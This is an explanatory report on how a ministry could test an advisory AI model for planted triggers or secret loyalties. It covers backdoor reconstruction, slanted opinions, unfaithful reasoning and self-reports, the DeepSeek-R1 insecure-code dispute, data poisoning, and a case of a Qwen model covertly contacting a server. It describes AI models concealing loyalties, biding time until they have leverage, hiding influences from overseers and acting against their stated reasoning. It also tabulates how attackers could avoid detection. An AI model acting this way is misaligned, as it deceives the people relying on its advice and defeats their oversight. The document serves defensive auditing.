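Neither method succeeded in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given a warning about bananas, the main method found adjustments that produced the warning, but the leading features had nothing to do with peanuts. The researchers also started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified model and tried to recover Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The quicker method ranked a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, among many unrelated features, and the main method found none.

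Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the project. They suggest that realistic triggers may be harder to reconstruct, or that one exact wording was a poor target because the model might naturally phrase its answer differently. The second problem would affect the ministry badly, as it would with BAIT. The ministry would also need access to the weights. But the last step of the blind test, trying combinations of candidate cues, requires only prompts.

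### Slanted opinions about a topic

The fixed replies in those experiments are very different from skewed advice. Das and colleagues came closer by training Llama 2 models to express slanted opinions about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. Some backdoors responded to the topic itself and others to particular words. GPT-5-nano rated how negative the answers were, on a scale equivalent to 0 to 1.

The unmodified model scored 0.13. The most positive slant lowered the score only to 0.10, while one topic-triggered method raised it to 0.53 without reducing the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Topic triggers generally produced stronger negative slants than word triggers.

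Das and colleagues give two reasons why negative slants were easier to plant than positive ones. The model was already fairly positive about these topics, so it had little room to become more so. The positive training answers were also less predictable to the model, so training had to change it more. Their average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 6.1 to 7.5, compared with 5.4 to 6.0 for the negative answers.

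The scale may exaggerate the difference because it measures negativity. A neutral answer and an enthusiastic one could both score 0, so some gains in enthusiasm would not show up.

If the finding holds for military advice, an attacker who wants to help R may find it easier to make the model harsh about R's opponents, or about holding firm, than to make it praise R. Investigators who look only for warmth towards R could miss this, so they should also compare, between the R and S versions, how the model describes the ministry's forces, its allies and the costs of fighting.

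A slant is also hard to recognise in a single answer. *SpecGuard* (2026) tests a detector on models that have the same trigger but different planted behaviours. The detector's ROC-AUC was at least 0.93 for phishing messages, unsafe security advice and insecure code. It was only 0.57, barely better than guessing, for a model that promoted a brand in conversations about technology. Since the models shared a trigger, the difficulty came from the subtlety of the output.

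### From a narrow trigger to the model's own judgement

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the 2026 paper that *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to continuous judgement, where the model looks for a chance to help its beneficiary in each situation. Action breadth runs from one act fixed in advance to whatever the model thinks would help most. The Jane Street warm-up model, which recited the golden ratio after the digits of pi, was meant to be narrow on both.

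Replay becomes less useful as the conditions that activate the manipulation become broader. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that with the broadest activation there is no fixed trigger to recover, because the model acts when it judges that conditions are favourable. Deleting either the ceasefire talks or the troop numbers might make the model slightly less likely to help R, but neither would be the trigger.

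Replay is also less reliable when the model can help R in many ways. If an edited scenario rules out standing down, the model might instead list R's preferred option first, and a count of stand-down recommendations would not detect this.

Ordinary sampling becomes more useful, because a loyalty that activates in many situations affects many answers. Suppose the ministry writes a large set of different crises and runs each once with R and once with S. If the loyalty raises the stand-down rate by 40 points whenever it activates, the number of crises needed for 80% power falls quickly:

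| Share of crises in which the loyalty activates | Average gap between R and S | Crises needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | about 158,000 |
| 5% | 2 points | about 6,500 |
| 25% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 50% | 20 points | about 80 |

The ministry can also search by beneficiary instead of by trigger. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes all insiders who could tamper with training. Comparing each of the 25 with a matched substitute is feasible and would take about 28,500 runs to detect a 10-point gap, after correcting for the number of tests. But *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* warns that each candidate needs tests across many kinds of situation, which would multiply the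 number of runs.

Sampling helps only if the model acts on its loyalty. A model that can judge its situation might also judge that someone would probably notice if it did. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that such a model would do best to behave well for a long time and wait until it had real leverage. Its behavior in routine crises would then reveal little, however broad its loyalty was. The loyalties Lamerton and Roger studied were deliberately narrow, so their results provide little evidence about how likely a model is to wait like this.

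### Following partial hits

When a trigger is made of meaning, the behaviour often spills over to related prompts, which helps investigators. Saxena trained another model with an instruction to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase, 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck" and 15% with "it's probably a duck". An investigator who tried either variant would have found a lead without knowing the original phrase.

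If the behaviour is normally rare, investigators can find even a weak lead in few runs. A prompt that causes the behaviour 10% of the time has about a 96% chance of causing it at least once in 30 runs. If the usual rate is 0.2%, 30 runs of an unrelated prompt would have only about a 6% chance of producing it. The investigators can then vary the promising prompt and keep the changes that raise the rate. The ministry would need more runs (about 80 with the prompt and 80 without it to detect a rise to 40%) because its model stands down 20% of the time anyway.

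Spillover also varies with the subject. Saxena found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 16% of the time without its trigger and 40% with it. For a similar model trained on dangerous sports advice, the figures were 2.5% and 25%. Saxena suggests that the behaviour is harder to confine in finance because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge. Military advice may be more like finance, but these experiments didn't test it.

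A careful attacker can remove much of the spillover. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their middle-sized model without examples of when to withhold the loyalty. It showed the planted behaviour in 22% of conversations that lacked the activation condition and in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones politically similar to the beneficiary. The 19% may be closer to 13%, because the automated judge flagged too many of these conversations. In their main models, the corresponding rates were at most 2.5% and 1%. Krčo and colleagues' speech backdoor and the federal-staff backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues tested also responded in some way to inputs that nearly matched their triggers, so the amount of spillover seems to depend heavily on the attack.

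Partial hits can also point to the wrong cause. If the ministry's model is most cautious about R, somewhat cautious about R's allies and normal about other states, a trigger planted for R may also be partly activating for similar states. But a model trained on many anxious articles about R and its allies would show the same pattern.

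## What are the model's own explanations worth?

Before the ministry can test combinations of cues, it needs a list of candidate cues, and the model's own words are an easy place to look for them. Investigators can read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, ask it afterwards why it recommended standing down, or ask it directly whether it has hidden aims. Some researchers value these accounts because they help predict what a model will do. Others point out that models, even ones nobody has tampered with, often leave out what changed their answer.

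### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

The best-known case for reading a model's reasoning dates from July 2025. Willison's *Grok* (2025) describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible reasoning included the statement that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the same conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that users saw this in fresh chats, so earlier conversation was not the cause.

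The search is better evidence than the reasoning around it. A model can write that it considered someone's opinion without having done so, but the search log records the query it ran and the posts that came back.

The reasoning also suggested testing the question's wording. When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments on both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine", so a single trace could not show how often Grok consulted Musk's views.

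The reasoning also did not fully explain the habit. Willison found no instruction about Musk in the system prompt and guessed that the habit came from the model's knowledge of its own origins, the cause xAI later gave. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company said this was not the policy it wanted, added a system prompt instruction to rely on independent analysis, and promised a fix to the model itself.

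### Explanations as predictions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help more generally. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and recorded each answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted how the first would answer a similar question with one or two details changed, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

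gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also scored about 2 to 4 points higher than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

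Roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than make it swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The ministry can catch the same kind of inconsistency by replacing R with S. If the model says it would avoid escalation with any rival of equal strength, it should recommend standing down just as often against S.

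Explanations helped least with these moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes diagnoses. Advice about war is probably more like the dilemmas than the diagnoses. The models also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open what would happen if they had one.

### Catching a backdoored classifier

Explanations can expose a backdoor if the attacker trained only the model's answers. Liu and Zou tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models that sorted texts into categories. Their five datasets covered film reviews (two sets), question types, toxic comments and news topics. The four attacks used planted words, a planted sentence, rare tokens or a trigger designed to blend into its context.

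Their method asks the classifier for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then measures how little the summary draws on the text:

drift = 1 − max(share of the summary's content words found in the text, similarity to the closest clause)

A summary that uses only words from the text scores 0, and one unrelated to the text scores close to 1. The defender sets the alarm level using 256 clean examples and doesn't need to know the trigger.

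With the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean texts, the method missed at most 1.9% of attacks on the first four datasets. On news topics, it missed about 1% on one model, but between 1% and 50% on the other, depending on the attack. It beat every competing detector in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The competitors included ONION; BBCaL, which edits the text and checks whether the label is stable; and several that check whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. One of the reasoning checks, Chain-of-Scrutiny, missed at least 88% of attacks in 36 of the 40 combinations. Checking the reasoning against the text was therefore much more useful than checking whether it supported the answer.

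The advantage disappeared when the attacker trained the explanations too. On news topics, the drift score was then little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Liu and Zou's follow-up check, which reruns the classifier on its own quotations, still missed 46% to 63% of attacks while flagging 10% of clean texts.

These results concern classifiers, not open-ended advice. A planted label is often wrong for the text, so little in the text supports it. But R's troop numbers and the risk of escalation, both in the briefing, can support advice to stand down, so the drift score would probably be low whether or not somebody had planted the lean.

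### Asking a model what it has learned

Direct questions are useful only if a model can describe what training has taught it. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who showed that models trained to behave in a certain way can sometimes, but not reliably, describe that behaviour.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews a stricter test, in which researchers trained two models to apply randomly chosen weights to the features of a choice. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they used, rising to about 0.75 after training on accurate reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. But they may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing how they decided, in which case an attacker might be able to store a false one.

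Naming a trigger is harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked two backdoored models to guess their own triggers, and both scored zero. The usual explanation is the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns to go from a trigger to a behaviour doesn't automatically learn to go from the behaviour back to the trigger. Training on reversed examples barely helped. The researchers then rewarded one guess over another if it set off the bad behaviour more often, and the models abruptly began to name their triggers. This method is close to a trigger search in which the model supplies the candidates, and it requires investigators to retrain the model and to know what misbehaviour they are looking for.

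Shenoy and colleagues instead trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights that makes it describe its learned behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly furthering Russia's geopolitical interests. An automated investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Two of the hidden behaviours had never come up under direct questioning, but appeared in 22% and 26% of answers with the adapter. On a copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had audited, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 quirks but never the objective behind them.

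The drawback is that a model may confidently describe a behaviour it doesn't have. This happened in 59% of all answers when Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the same adapter on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. Their own adapter, trained separately for each suspect model, cut the rate to 29% and detected every behaviour at least some of the time, but it requires the suspect model's weights and the data from its later training.

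Without such tools, a denial means little. In Lamerton and Roger's audit, direct questions and similar techniques exposed the loyalty only when the auditor already knew the politician's name. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) shows that researchers can test whether a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause inside the model. So far the test works only in a simple setting, and it can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones.

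### What written reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence against trusting a model's written reasoning comes from planting hints in multiple-choice questions. If a hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's own test of 12 open models found rates from 40% to 90%, with an overall rate of 54% for sycophantic hints. These figures are approximate because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart, and agreement was particularly poor on sycophancy.

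Suppose the analyst made a dovish remark and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. At Young's rate for sycophantic hints, the reasoning would omit the remark 46% of the time even if the remark had changed the advice. If the reasoning would always omit a remark that had no effect, the omission is about 2.2 times as probable without influence as with it. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, the ratio is only 1.3. A 50% prior probability that the remark changed the advice would fall to 32% at Young's rate or 43% at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so the omission is far from ruling out influence.

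Instructing a model to report influences can also lead it to report ones that aren't there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models and found that warning them about monitoring made no significant difference. When the prompt told them to look for hints, they mentioned most of the real ones, but also appeared to report hints in 68% of trials that contained none. That figure may be too high because Mehta searched the answers for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a statement that there was no hint could have counted as a report of one.

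A model may fail to mention a hint it used even if it has no hidden aim. Developers often reward reasoning models for the right final answer, whether or not the reasoning fully explains it. Chen and colleagues, as reported by Young, found that when such training made models exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Sycophancy can be just as hard to see in the reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested models under eight turns of pressure from a user. In strong reasoning models, the most common failure was that the reasoning stayed correct while the final answer changed to a wrong one. The ministry should therefore check whether the recommendation follows from the reasoning above it.

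*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can omit the hint and still be faithful. For example, a dovish remark might make the model think about casualties first, and those thoughts might produce the recommendation. The reasoning would describe the later steps accurately but leave out the remark that prompted them, which is what the ministry wants to know about. Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests depend on hints swaying the model, which they expect to happen less as models improve.

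### Asking why afterwards

An explanation given afterwards is a new piece of text, and the model can write a sensible one without identifying the real cause. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into models' reasoning telling them to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Some of the sentences gave an extreme reason (hatred of humans) and others a plausible one. The models usually left the item out. The researchers then asked why, and counted how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own:

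| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |

Otherwise, the models often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The inserted sentences were artificial, so the rates may differ when the reasoning is a model's own. But the experiment shows that a model can give a respectable explanation for its answer without mentioning what caused it.

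Careful reading may not solve this. *OPBACKDOOR* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI inspectors shown plausible reasoning missed a backdoor that comparing matched cases exposed.

### Testing what the model discloses

The ministry should treat anything the model discloses as a lead and test it by replay:

| What the model produces | What to run next |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that mentions the analyst's reluctance to fight | The R and S prompts with a dovish remark, a hawkish one and none |
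| A search for one party's statements | The same prompt with those search results removed or replaced |
| An explanation that cites the ceasefire talks | The R and S prompts with and without the talks |
| An admission that it favours R | The same question about S, T and U, then new crises in which R gains if the ministry fights |

The last row begins with the same question about other states because a model's admission that it favours R is very weak evidence if it also admits to favouring S, T and U.

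A plausible explanation is only weak evidence that a model hasn't been sabotaged. If 99% of unsabotaged models and 95% of sabotaged ones could give a sensible reason for standing down, hearing one would lower the estimated chance of sabotage from 10% to about 9.6%. The ministry should therefore run the same comparisons between R and S however convincing the model's explanation is.

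## Was a trigger planted or did it arise by accident?

Even if the ministry's comparisons confirm that a particular condition changes its model's advice, the effect may have arisen by accident. A prominent real dispute of this kind concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. It appeared to write less secure code when its prompt mentioned groups and places that are politically sensitive in China.

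### The DeepSeek-R1 study

The finding comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike is a security vendor, so it gains when customers worry about flawed code. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and gave them to R1 with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". They then added phrases unrelated to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts to each model they tested. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also graded 85 of the responses, and compared with those grades, the grading model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

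CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time. Its code was also significantly less secure after mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, even though it had planned the task in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so a filter or an altered system prompt on DeepSeek's servers can't explain these results.

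Fifty tasks run five times make 250 runs for each version of the prompt. If the baseline also had 250 runs, then:

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 2.2

That z-score exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. But the study had 120 other versions to compare with the baseline, and about two of them would show an increase this large by chance. Correcting for 120 comparisons raises the threshold to about 3.5. Even if the researchers had known the baseline rate exactly, z would be only 3.3.

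The baseline itself may also be the wrong one. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays earlier CrowdStrike figures from the Washington Post. R1's code for an industrial control system had flaws 22.8% of the time when the request named no group or place, and 42.1% when it was for the Islamic State. If these figures come from the same test, nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2% came from the industrial control system, and Tibet added only 4.4 points:

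| Comparison | Rates | z, with 250 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase, against a control system in Tibet | 19.0% and 27.2% | 2.2 |
| A control system, against one in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 1.1 |
| A control system, against one for the Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | 4.6 |

Only the Islamic State result passes the corrected threshold. R1 refused 61% of requests made on the group's behalf, which would leave about 100 answers to grade, but the result would still narrowly pass with that smaller sample. However, a model could treat the Islamic State differently without any Chinese political training.

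Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, since it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. The general finding could still be firmer than the Tibet example. The published lists of phrases fit a design that combined nine options for the group or place with 12 general settings (each list including "none") and tested 13 named organisations separately, for a total of 9 × 12 + 13 = 121 versions. Each group or place would then have appeared in 3,000 runs, enough to detect a rise of about 3 percentage points. CrowdStrike does not report those totals.

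The design has another weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Apart from the United States, every place or group on the list is politically sensitive in China. R1 might write worse code for any client that programmers rarely mention, and this test could not distinguish that from a response to political sensitivity. A few requests on behalf of Bhutan or Portugal would have helped separate the two explanations.

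### Attempts to repeat the result

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes testing two of the prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. The triggers made no noticeable difference. They also made none on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that comes with an automatic code checker in place of a language model as judge.

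These failures are weak evidence against the original finding. With 100 runs per trigger, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time; with 282 runs, it would do so about 64% of the time. In the first test, the grader rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without any trigger, so the rate had little room to rise. The difference between 19% and 85% suggests the two teams used very different tasks or standards. gersonkroiz warns that the failure may be due to the replication's approach, because CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

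Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) comes closest to a replication on a later DeepSeek model. Booz Allen tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, using the same form of system prompt with 27 triggers, one of them "for a financial institution based in Tibet". However, it published no separate vulnerability figure for Tibet, and it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs because of refusals.

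Booz Allen mainly compared a neutral user with one working for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities for the government user, while V4-Pro showed a much smaller increase. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's code became more secure. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, it sells AI evaluation services, so it has a stake in the subject.

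The security firm Hirundo found a gap in the same direction for Qwen3-Coder. Of the applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor, 70% had vulnerabilities, compared with 59% for a Chinese one (*ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая*, 2026). *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) gives the same difference in relative terms, describing the American contractor's code as 19% more likely to be hackable. The gap disappeared after a change to the model's parameters, which suggests that the cause was in the model but doesn't show how it got there.

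Tom's Hardware reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients in CrowdStrike's tests. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that Chinese models sabotage American users.

Copies of the same model can also behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics with those of mostly Western models. The public version of R1 diverged from these models, but the version on Amazon's cloud service did not.

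### Policy, accident or sabotage

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. Those associations may then have made its code worse. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

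The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives more weight to intent in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). It attributes the flaws to the model's inherent biases rather than poor training data, arguing that they appeared only after R1 had finished reasoning. But the sudden change CrowdStrike describes at that point is from planning an answer to refusing, not from secure to insecure code. Even an inherent bias would not show that anyone wanted insecure code.

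Tom's Hardware relays other possible explanations, including that there is much less training material for programmers in Tibet than for those in the United States, and that DeepSeek tried harder to please American customers. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking R1 for code for other places that programmers seldom write about, such as Bhutan. If that code is as bad as the code for Tibet, politics is probably not the reason.

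Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation by training a clean model to refuse political requests about an invented group, with no code in the training data, and then asking it to write software for that group. If the code became less secure, this would show that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it did in R1.

### How a trigger can arise without a plan

CrowdStrike's explanation relies on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to write code with security holes then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples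 presented the insecure code as educational. The models therefore seem to have learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as from its flaws.

Such behaviour can also acquire a trigger, as it did in Saxena's medical-advice model, which rarely misbehaved without the formatting instruction used in its training. A developer could create the same pattern by accident if all the hostile examples in the training data concerned one group. CrowdStrike's explanation requires the reverse effect, in which political training leads to insecure code, so these experiments support it only indirectly.

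The training examples don't have to be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It began to behave as though it were the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail was harmful or identified him, but together they led the model to adopt his persona.

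Another of their experiments produced a trigger that was absent from the training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the original character. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from information about the films that the model already had.

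The researchers designed these datasets to produce surprising results, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary development, but they show that screening documents one at a time can miss the cause. If the supplier had trained the ministry's model on memos from before a peace treaty with R, the model might advise as though the treaty didn't exist, even though every memo was accurate at the time.

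A model can also inherit a trait from another model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also showed a stronger preference for owls, although owls never appeared in the data. The preference carried over when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones.

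Evidence from DeepSeek's models is mixed. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that this model's biases were often more extreme than R1's. The bias probably did not pass through the hidden route that Cloud and colleagues describe, because Llama and R1 have different base models. It may have been in the content of R1's answers, or Llama may already have had a similar weakness. Comparing the Llama version with its own base model would help separate these explanations, but CrowdStrike does not name the Western models whose results it presents, so we can't tell whether that base model is among them.

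In a newer test, described in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, a model that the company CTGT trained on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, but the new model acknowledged the evidence. CTGT builds customised models for businesses, so it benefits if customers believe that this kind of training, called distillation, is safe.

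Some apparent triggers may simply reflect the general instability of models. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that changing a single character in a prompt can alter the security of the code it produces. But in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), descriptions of the user produced no systematic pattern in the security of code from GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5. Instability alone is therefore a poor explanation if one phrase consistently makes code worse across many tasks.

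### Why a planted trigger need not implicate the developer

If the trigger was planted, someone outside the company that built the model may have done it. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training sets grew. An outsider who can get a few hundred pages into the web text that a developer collects may therefore not need any access to the company.

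Other people could plant a trigger too. A data supplier could slip documents into a batch it sells, a contractor could alter examples during later training, and anyone can retrain an open model and upload the altered copy. If the ministry downloaded its model from a third party, one of the first checks would be to compare the file with the developer's original.

The 250-document result doesn't show that 250 documents would plant a subtle political skew in a model the size of R1, or that the skew would survive later training. The backdoor in the main experiments made a model write gibberish after a fixed phrase, which is much simpler than a slight preference for R in a crisis. The largest model tested was also far smaller than R1.

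The same result also makes an accidental trigger easier to imagine. If a few hundred documents can teach a model a strange association, a website that repeats one odd template across hundreds of pages might teach it one unintentionally.

### Signs of design

Certain features of a trigger may suggest that somebody designed it. All of them can also arise innocently, and an attacker who expects an investigation can avoid them:

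| Sign | An innocent route to it | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is arbitrary, such as a reference number | Every pessimistic war-game report in the training data carried that number | Choose a natural trigger, such as R's name |
| The behaviour stops on near misses | The developer trained the model on a precise list of restricted topics, with permitted ones for contrast | Leave out the contrasting examples and let the behaviour spill over |
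| The skew always helps the same party | Human raters or the available writing favoured that party | Add some advice that hurts the beneficiary |
| The base model lacks the skew | Later training introduced an ordinary preference | Poison the original training text, so that the base model has the skew too |
| The model conceals the behaviour | Training rewarded final answers, whether or not the reasoning matched them | Let the model defend its advice openly with respectable reasons |

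An arbitrary trigger is probably the most telling of these, because little in ordinary writing would connect a reference number with advice about war. It is still not conclusive, as the false triggers in the Jane Street contest showed. The ministry should search the training data for documents that contain the number. R1's apparent triggers are subjects that Chinese developers have a public, legal reason to treat differently, so they are not arbitrary.

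Pairs of nearly identical requests are a useful way to test for sharp boundaries. Booz Allen asked models to build or check software for US agencies, with one request in each pair concerning China and the other Russia. It reports that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's own average refusal rates for China-related tasks, which Help Net Security gives as 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 80% for MiniMax M2.5. A perfectly sharp boundary would suggest that somebody had taught the models to distinguish the two subjects, but published censorship rules could explain that without any secret plan.

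A consistent beneficiary can be hard to identify. Any hacker who finds a flaw in a Tibetan organisation's software can exploit it, so Beijing would not be the only one to benefit from R1's insecure code. Even when the beneficiary is clear, the pattern is better evidence of the skew's direction than of its origin. The broad preference for China that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen after later training showed two of the signs in the table, yet it could have been an accident.

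Even concealment, which looks the most sinister, can mislead, as a case from October 2026 shows. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports on a security test by Cohere, a Canadian company that competes with Alibaba. Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

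The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* describes an innocent explanation proposed by outside researchers. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice exercises in using a computer. If those exercises routinely stored files on the company's own servers, the model could have learned to send files there by default. Critics also objected that Cohere steered the model towards the behaviour when investigating its cause, by giving it the start of a network command to complete. Alibaba's records could show whether the exercises used the Beijing server, which further testing of the model's answers could not establish.

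## How much proof does a charge of sabotage need?

Alibaba's records might explain why its model contacted Beijing, but the ministry may have to decide what to do about its own model before anyone produces such records. People disagree about how sure the ministry should be before it acts. Some would hold every accusation to the same high standard, because a false charge of sabotage can ruin a company or worsen a conflict. Others would let the standard vary with the action, so the ministry could stop using a model on a suspicion too weak to justify accusing R. Still others would act without any proof of manipulation, because they consider a supplier who could tamper with a model undetected too great a risk already.

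### From test results to a probability

Suppose 1 in 1,000 advisory models is sabotaged. Among 100,000 models, 100 would be sabotaged and 99,900 innocent. The ministry's replays show that its model leans towards R only when the user is a dovish deputy minister. If 60% of sabotaged models and 3% of innocent ones would show a pattern like this, the likelihood ratio is 20. About 60 sabotaged and 3,000 innocent models would show the pattern, so the chance that the ministry's model is sabotaged is only about 2%.

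The ministry then finds that no reference model has the same pattern. If this is ten times as probable with sabotage as without it, the odds become:

(1 / 999) × 20 × 10 ≈ 0.20, which is a probability of 0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 17%

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tests are independent once we know whether the model is sabotaged, and they probably aren't. An unsabotaged model with such an odd pattern probably had something unusual in its training, such as the war-game reports, and that would also make it differ from other models. If the comparison adds only a factor of 3 once the replay result is known, the probability of sabotage is about 6%. Errors that the reference models share can weaken the comparison further.

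Now suppose the supplier's records show that several hundred near-identical articles about R entered the training data in one night, from a website that has since vanished. If this is 100 times as probable with sabotage as without it, a 17% probability of sabotage rises to about 95%, and a 6% probability rises to about 86%.

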